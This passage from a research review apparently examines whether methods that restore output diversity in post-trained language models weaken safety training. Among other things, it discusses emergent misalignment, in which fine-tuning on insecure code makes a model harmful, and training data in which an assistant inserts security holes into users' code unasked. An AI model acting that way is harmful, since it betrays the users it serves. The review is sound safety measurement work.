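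This error could make the estimate of $\alpha$ too high or too low. If harmful answers are usually less typical than safe ones, part of the measured $\alpha$ is disapproval of harm, and a developer who trained the bias away completely would lose some protection against harmful answers. If harmful answers are usually more typical, the true bias is larger than the estimate. The published figures don't show which is the case.

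The size of the reward gap between two answers also matters. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, a gap of 0.8 produces the factor of $e^{-8}$ in the earlier example. A gap of 0.05, perhaps for a slightly condescending tone, multiplies the condescending answer's odds by only about 0.6. If its base odds are again 1:4 and $\gamma$ is 1.5, the trained model gives that answer 7% of the time. Removing the typicality bias raises this to 13%.

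Removing the bias roughly doubles the odds of both the dangerous answer and the condescending one. The dangerous answer remains rare, going from one in 24,000 to one in 12,000, but users start to see the condescending one regularly. Mildly bad answers are therefore the most likely to return in noticeable numbers, and a test that looks only for dangerous instructions would miss them.

### Does safety training cause the narrowing?

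If training a model to refuse made its stories more alike, restoring their variety would mean interfering with the refusals. If other parts of post-training are responsible, a developer could change those and leave the safety training alone. The best evidence on this comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who measured 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

Olmo 3 has three branches, all built from the same base model. The Think branch, which reasons before it answers, was first fine-tuned on about 2.3 million worked answers from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct branch, which answers directly, started from the Think model at this stage and was fine-tuned on about 2.2 million further examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero branch had only reinforcement learning. The table gives the change in embedding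 diversity, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Branch | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the diversity loss in the Think branch came from imitating two models, before any preference training. Fine-tuning on broader data then brought back a median of 40% of the lost diversity in the Instruct branch. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the choice of training examples affects when and how sharply diversity falls, and they recommend drawing examples from many different models.

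Diversity also falls on tasks where a model has nothing to refuse. After fine-tuning, the Think model kept only 36% of the base model's diversity on grade-school maths questions. Safety training is very unlikely to be the main cause of that loss.

This doesn't rule out a contribution from safety training elsewhere. Karouzos and colleagues didn't test a version of the model trained without the safety examples, and none of their 15 tasks measures refusals. The branches also aren't directly comparable, because Instruct started from a model that had already collapsed.

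RL-Zero is limited evidence that a developer can keep variety through post-training, because it kept much else from the base model too. A judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, but preferred the Think and Instruct stories more than 97% of the time. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the grade-school maths questions on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. It also did not go through the two stages in which developers usually teach a model to refuse, so its diversity score does not show that a model can be both varied and safe.

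Karouzos and colleagues also separated useful from harmful narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers. They measured the diversity of all 16 answers to a question, then of the correct answers alone. If training lowers overall diversity by 0.10 and diversity among correct answers by 0.06, 60% of the loss is harmful narrowing among correct answers, and the other 40% is useful because it comes from giving fewer wrong ones.

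By this measure, reduced variety among correct answers made up 83% of the lost diversity on a test of following precise instructions and 57% to 64% on maths. It made up 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on a second. Fully restoring the base model's diversity on the second programming test would mostly bring back incorrect programs.

Researchers could apply the same calculation to safety by labelling answers as safe or harmful instead of right or wrong, then comparing the variety of all answers with that of the safe ones. This would show how much of the variety a method recovers comes from answers that developers had tried to suppress.

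Karouzos and colleagues also claim that changes at inference time alone, without retraining, can't fix the collapse. If that were true, prompting couldn't bring back much suppressed behaviour either. But their evidence comes from one intervention, stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answer, and their own figures show that it restored variety on some tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the finished Think model's diversity score from 0.161 to 0.323 without changing the weights, compared with 0.353 for the base model. The summaries also got much worse, so part of the recovered variety was probably error.

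### Drifting back towards the base model

Methods that retrain a model carry a risk that prompting doesn't, because further training can weaken what the model learned earlier. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call the tendency to return to pretraining behaviour elasticity. They measure how well a model fits a dataset by how far it could compress it, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. They prove that when a small amount of new training data disturbs a model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

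$$|\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta D_{\text{KL}} \approx \text{constant}$$

They compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches a weak spring more than a stiff one. Olmo 3's base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. If each of the 2.3 million fine-tuning examples had 5,000 tokens (assumed here only for scale), the fine-tuning data would be about 500 times smaller, and the model's fit to it would worsen about 500 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

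The proof assumes the datasets are independent and accounts for their size but not for the content of the new examples. A set of varied, polite stories in the assistant's usual style isn't independent of its earlier training, so it might do much less damage than the formula implies. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, performance fell quickly under further fine-tuning and then levelled off near the pretraining distribution. The effect was stronger in larger models.

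*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual training examples. It argues that reversion comes mainly from examples with large gradients, where the target text is very different from what the assistant would have written. Training for variety depends on such examples, because training on text the assistant was already likely to write would not add variety. Samuel and colleagues rewrite base-model answers to improve their quality, and this step might also reduce reversion.

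*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between a retrained assistant and its base model. Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning an assistant on code with security holes made it give harmful replies to unrelated questions. Giordani suspected that the model was returning to base behaviour, and compared three versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder: the base model, the assistant, and the assistant after training on insecure code.

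The comparison used existing texts, 400 from each dataset. Giordani measured the log-probability each model gave to a reply, where a value closer to zero means the model was more likely to write it. Giordani also measured the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions.

| Replies | Log-probability: base | Assistant | After insecure code | Entropy: base | Assistant | After insecure code |
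|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | −171 | −235 | −165 | 1.48 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Implicitly toxic remarks | −115 | −187 | −101 | 2.11 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| Ordinary instructions | −95 | −124 | −82 | 1.98 | 1.11 | 1.38 |
| TruthfulQA answers | −43 | −77 | −34 | 2.19 | 1.14 | 1.40 |

On harmful text, the retrained model is much closer to the base model than to the assistant it came from. Its internal activations stay close to the assistant's in the early layers and move towards the base model's in the later ones. Giordani concludes that retraining on insecure code wore away the earlier safety training instead of teaching new misbehaviour.

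But the last two rows show the same pattern on harmless text, as Giordani acknowledges. An assistant with a narrow style gives a low probability to almost anything it wouldn't write, whether a threat or a fact about watermelon seeds. The probabilities are therefore good evidence that the retrained model lost some of the assistant's habits, but weak evidence that it lost its safety training in particular.

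The entropy figures also count against the idea that harm and variety return together. On harmful instructions, retraining raised the log-probability of harmful text slightly above the base model's but restored only about a third of the entropy lost in post-training. Entropy along a fixed text isn't the same as variety among a model's own answers, but it's the closest measure the study offers.

Giordani didn't test any methods for restoring variety, so the results can't show that those methods have the same effect. In the training examples, an assistant slipped security holes into users' code without being asked, whereas diversity methods usually train on answers that have passed a quality check. The effect seems to depend heavily on what the examples imply about the assistant. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked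 for the flaws for legitimate purposes, such as testing a security scanner, and those models didn't become broadly harmful.

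## What safety tests of diversity methods have found

In theory, a method that restores variety could add almost no harm or bring back a good deal of it. Finding out which requires measurement, and few measurements have been published. The most direct one is of verbalized sampling.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues sent 353 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public safety benchmark, to six models and scored the replies with the benchmark's own judge. Two of the models were open, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 70B, and the other four were Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines.

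| Way of asking | Average refusal rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 98.22% | ±1.22 |
| Direct request, reasoning first | 98.58% | ±0.84 |
| One at a time, in one conversation | 98.60% | ±0.62 |
| Plain list | 97.20% | ±1.41 |
| Verbalized sampling | 97.45% | ±1.29 |
| Verbalized sampling, reasoning first | 97.81% | ±1.81 |
| Verbalized sampling over several turns | 97.91% | ±0.88 |

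Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't compromise safety, and no single difference in the table clearly exceeds the noise. The gap between direct requests and basic verbalized sampling is 0.77 points, with a standard error of about 0.7 points if the spreads are standard deviations across the six models, as they appear to be. But a true drop of two points would also fit the data, and it would more than double the share of harmful requests that get through, from 1.8% to 3.8%.

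The paper compares every variant with a plain direct request. Verbalized sampling's refusal rate was also lower than that of its closest counterpart, by 0.77 points in the basic version, 0.77 with reasoning and 0.69 over several turns. The pattern across methods is more suggestive than any single gap. All four methods that ask for several answers in one reply refused less often than all three that ask for one. If the seven methods were equally safe, that ordering would come up by chance about one time in 35. It deserves less weight than those odds suggest, because the pattern was found after the fact and the list methods resemble one another. If the effect is real, it probably comes from asking for a list, since the plain list had the lowest refusal rate.

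The risk to a user also depends on whether the judge scored each candidate or the whole list, which the paper's account of the test doesn't specify. If 2.55% of candidates are harmful and failures are independent, about 12% of lists of five contain a harmful answer. If failures cluster in the same few lists, the figure is much closer to 2.55%. Clustering therefore lowers the risk for someone who sees all five candidates, but not for someone who gets one drawn at random.

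In the paper's example, the method produced several differently worded refusals to a question about starting a forest fire. One simply declined, another warned that starting fires is illegal and dangerous, and another appealed to the user to respect nature. The method varied the wording but not the decision to refuse, as a developer would want.

### Training

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) measured both safety and diversity in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, though they compared ways of training an assistant rather than ways of restoring diversity. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on ordinary instructions and then applied four kinds of preference training: DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO. PPO is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. KTO resembles DPO but learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. ORPO learns from pairs while continuing the fine-tuning,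 without a KL penalty. The researchers also tested best-of-N, in which the fine-tuned model writes 16 answers and a reward model picks one.

The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests, first at temperature 0.1 and then at 1.0. The safety training data came from PKU-SafeRLHF, so the other two sets test how well the training carries over. Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses and agreed with human experts on 98.4% of the labels they checked.

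| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (2,465 prompts) | BeaverTails (700) | DataAdvisor (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 17.4%, 19.5% | 57.9%, 58.1% | 91.4%, 91.3% |
| Best-of-N | 13.3%, 8.0% | 54.0%, 45.3% | 88.1%, 73.9% |
| ORPO | 7.4%, 8.5% | 39.0%, 41.6% | 50.1%, 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.5%, 4.0% | 31.2%, 28.6% | 37.1%, 34.3% |
| PPO | 6.1%, 5.2% | 18.0%, 17.9% | 0.4%, 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.9%, 1.5% | 12.6%, 11.0% | 2.6%, 2.4% |

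The more varied models looked less safe, partly because of differences in training data. On an embedding measure, every kind of preference training except ORPO made answers more alike than fine-tuning alone did, and ORPO was the least safe of the four kinds. The safety failures of the model that was only fine-tuned are weak evidence about the effect of variety, because it had seen no safety data, while the preference training used a mixture of ordinary and safety examples.

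Comparing the two temperatures is fairer because the weights stay the same. The higher temperature made answers more varied with every method, yet the share of harmful requests answered fell in 13 of the 18 comparisons. The clearest exception is PPO on DataAdvisor, where the rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. With one answer per prompt, failures would have risen from 4 to 20, an increase probably too large to be chance. Janiak and colleagues also found no loss of factual accuracy at the higher temperature. They suspect that preference training makes models overconfident, and that temperature therefore has little effect on their answers.

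Best-of-N improved most at the higher temperature. Variety seems to have helped because the reward model was trained on safety data, and more varied candidates included more refusals for it to choose from. At a temperature of 1.0, the fine-tuned model refused about 9% of DataAdvisor requests, so if its answers were independent, 77% of sets of 16 would include a refusal. But Best-of-N refused only 26% of the time. Either the refusals were concentrated on a few requests, or the reward model often scored a harmful answer above a refusal.

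#### Keeping raters' disagreements

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested the effects of variety in the judgements a model learns from. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate the toxicity of answers to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale, with about three raters per answer. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on five versions of these ratings, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the trained models' answers.

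| How the training data handled disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues stress that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that disagreement among raters may be an essential safety signal. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though, like voting, it merges each answer's ratings into one number. Voting probably did worse because it ignores how strongly a minority objects. If three people rate an answer's toxicity 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 but the average is 3, because the average still counts the one strong objection.

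Requiring full agreement among raters may have produced a poor result simply because it left too little training data. Raters disagreed about 85% of the 1,761 answers, so only about 260 would remain.

This experiment doesn't support the fear that including more people's views makes a model more toxic. However, it doesn't test output diversity, because the trained models answered at a temperature of zero. It also didn't measure refusals.

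#### Varied refusals

Refusals are among the least varied things an assistant writes. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes them as a narrow set of responses that depend little on the details of the request. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested whether widening that set helps. Its training examples paired a refusal with an explanation, and one version replaced the standard refusal with 15 phrasings in different tones, such as formal or sympathetic. The retrained models helped more often with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Training on the explanations alone worked even better. So some of the uniformity in refusals may make a model less helpful, and a developer can reduce that uniformity without using text from a base model.

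### Joint writing with a base model

Wang and colleagues compared their method, joint writing, with other methods on 11 measures of diversity and two of quality, and also tested mathematics and instruction-following. None of these tests measured safety. They criticise diversity training because changing a model's output distribution can compromise safety, but joint writing also changes that distribution, by letting a model with no safety training choose some of the words.

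Their analysis of which model writes which parts of an answer gives a reason to test this method soon. On all three of their main tasks, the base model contributed most near the start of an answer and less as it went on. A model also usually settles whether to refuse near the start. For example, if the assistant's first token is "I", the next word could begin a refusal or an offer to help.

They acknowledge that greater diversity "might amplify harmful generations if safeguards are not in place". They recommend the usual content filters and say they designed the method for open-ended writing, not for safety-critical uses.

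### Random seeds and temperature

Ordinary random sampling can also change whether a model refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got answers with different labels.

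The share of requests whose label changed among the five answers at a single temperature rose steadily:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

Yet full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1.0 (3.0%). Larsen suggests that some high-temperature answers were too muddled to help anyone. Inconsistency can also rise without any change in the average compliance rate. If a model always answers one harmful request and always refuses another, random sampling may make it occasionally refuse the first and occasionally answer the second.

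Many of the requests with changing labels were ones whose harm is debatable. A request was unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. Nearly 90% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Counting partial help as refusal cut the overall share of requests with changing labels from 24.9% to 11.4%.

The judge's labels were also somewhat noisy. At a temperature of zero, it gave different labels to identical answers on 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen2.5 repeated itself exactly. It did this on only 1 of 643 such requests for Llama, so judge noise is unlikely to explain most of Llama's rise from 5.1% to 23.6%.

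Neither Larsen nor Janiak and colleagues tested temperatures above 1.0, where sampling widens the trained model's own distribution. Their results suggest that ordinary sampling makes refusals less consistent without making them rarer on average. But the higher temperatures matter most to someone trying to restore a base model's variety, and in theory, harmful answers could become much more common at 1.5 or 2.

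### Rare failures

Most safety benchmarks would miss a small change in how often a rare failure occurs. According to *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), they typically take one answer per prompt at a fixed setting, often a temperature of zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much this can miss. They also used StrongREJECT, in a version with 313 requests, and counted the requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

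| Model | One answer at temperature 0 | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The comparison changes both the temperature and the number of attempts, so it doesn't show that temperature made the models less safe. Over 10,000 attempts, even a request with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will probably produce a harmful answer. But a diversity method could raise a failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and a test like the one of verbalized sampling could not detect it, because the average refusal rate would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In a million such requests, the number of harmful answers would rise from about 10 to about 100.

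Measuring rare failures also requires a very accurate judge. If a judge misclassified 1 in 10,000 safe answers as harmful, it would mark 63% of requests as failures even for a model whose answers were all safe. The result for Olmo suggests that this judge is more accurate, because even if all of Olmo's apparent failures were false alarms, its false-alarm rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. That rate could be higher for models that write differently from Olmo.

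Cruder judges can distort the result much more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test that collected 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests, which used no special wording. The share of requests with at least one failure was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. The 100% came from a judge that counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a failure. A diversity method that only reworded refusals would do badly on such a test without making the model less safe.

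### Agents, milder harms and newer models

Tests of single replies provide little evidence about the safety of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. If wider sampling raised the chance of a harmful action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per step, the chance of at least one harmful action over a 200-step task would rise from 2% to 18%. Refusals may not help, because each step can look harmless by itself. Researchers have built safety benchmarks for agents, but none of the studies covered here ran a diversity method on one.

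Refusal rates also miss milder harms such as condescension, stereotypes and false health claims. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of many models, argues against treating the model that refuses most as the safest. It found that models protect some demographic groups better than others, and suggests that safety training data include too few examples of abuse of disabled people. A diversity method could therefore leave the average refusal rate unchanged while bringing back abuse of a poorly protected group. In Ali and colleagues' study, men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, so how much a method appears to reduce safety may depend on who rates the answers.

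The models that Zhang, Janiak, Larsen, Angell and their colleagues tested came out between 2023 and 2025, and most have fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* attributes differences in refusal behaviour mainly to post-training rather than to a model's architecture. If that is right, we can't safely assume that a result holds for a new model whose developer has changed the post-training. The newer model might be safer, for instance because it checks its own list before replying, or less safe because it follows an unusual format more faithfully.

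### A test that could settle the question

A better experiment would give the same model the same prompts with and without a diversity method and change nothing else. It would need several features that the existing tests lack:

1. The comparison includes a direct request, a plain list, and a list of five rewordings of one answer. If the list of rewordings causes as many failures as the varied list, the format is to blame and not the variety.
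2. Each method runs at several strengths, and researchers compare methods at equal levels of functional diversity. Otherwise a method could look safe only because it restores very little.
3. The prompts include clearly harmful requests, harmless ones that resemble them, and ordinary requests that leave room for slurs, myths or bad advice. Some of the tasks have an agent act over many steps.
4. Each prompt gets many answers. Researchers report how often a randomly drawn candidate is harmful and how often a list contains any harmful candidate, for each prompt as well as on average.
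5. People who don't know which method produced an answer check a sample of the judge's labels, including some of the answers it called safe. The judge also scores some identical answers twice.

An experiment would need about 5,600 independent answers per method from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in failures from 1.78% to 2.55%, the increase seen with basic verbalized sampling. Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the real number is higher, and collecting more answers per prompt can't replace using more prompts. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 would take about 235,000 answers per method.

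Testing each method at several strengths would best show whether variety can be increased without making harmful answers more common. If harmful answers become steadily more common as variety increases, with every method and on every model, then it is hard to increase one without the other. If some methods restore as much variety as others with no increase in harmful answers, then the risk comes from how a method adds variety.
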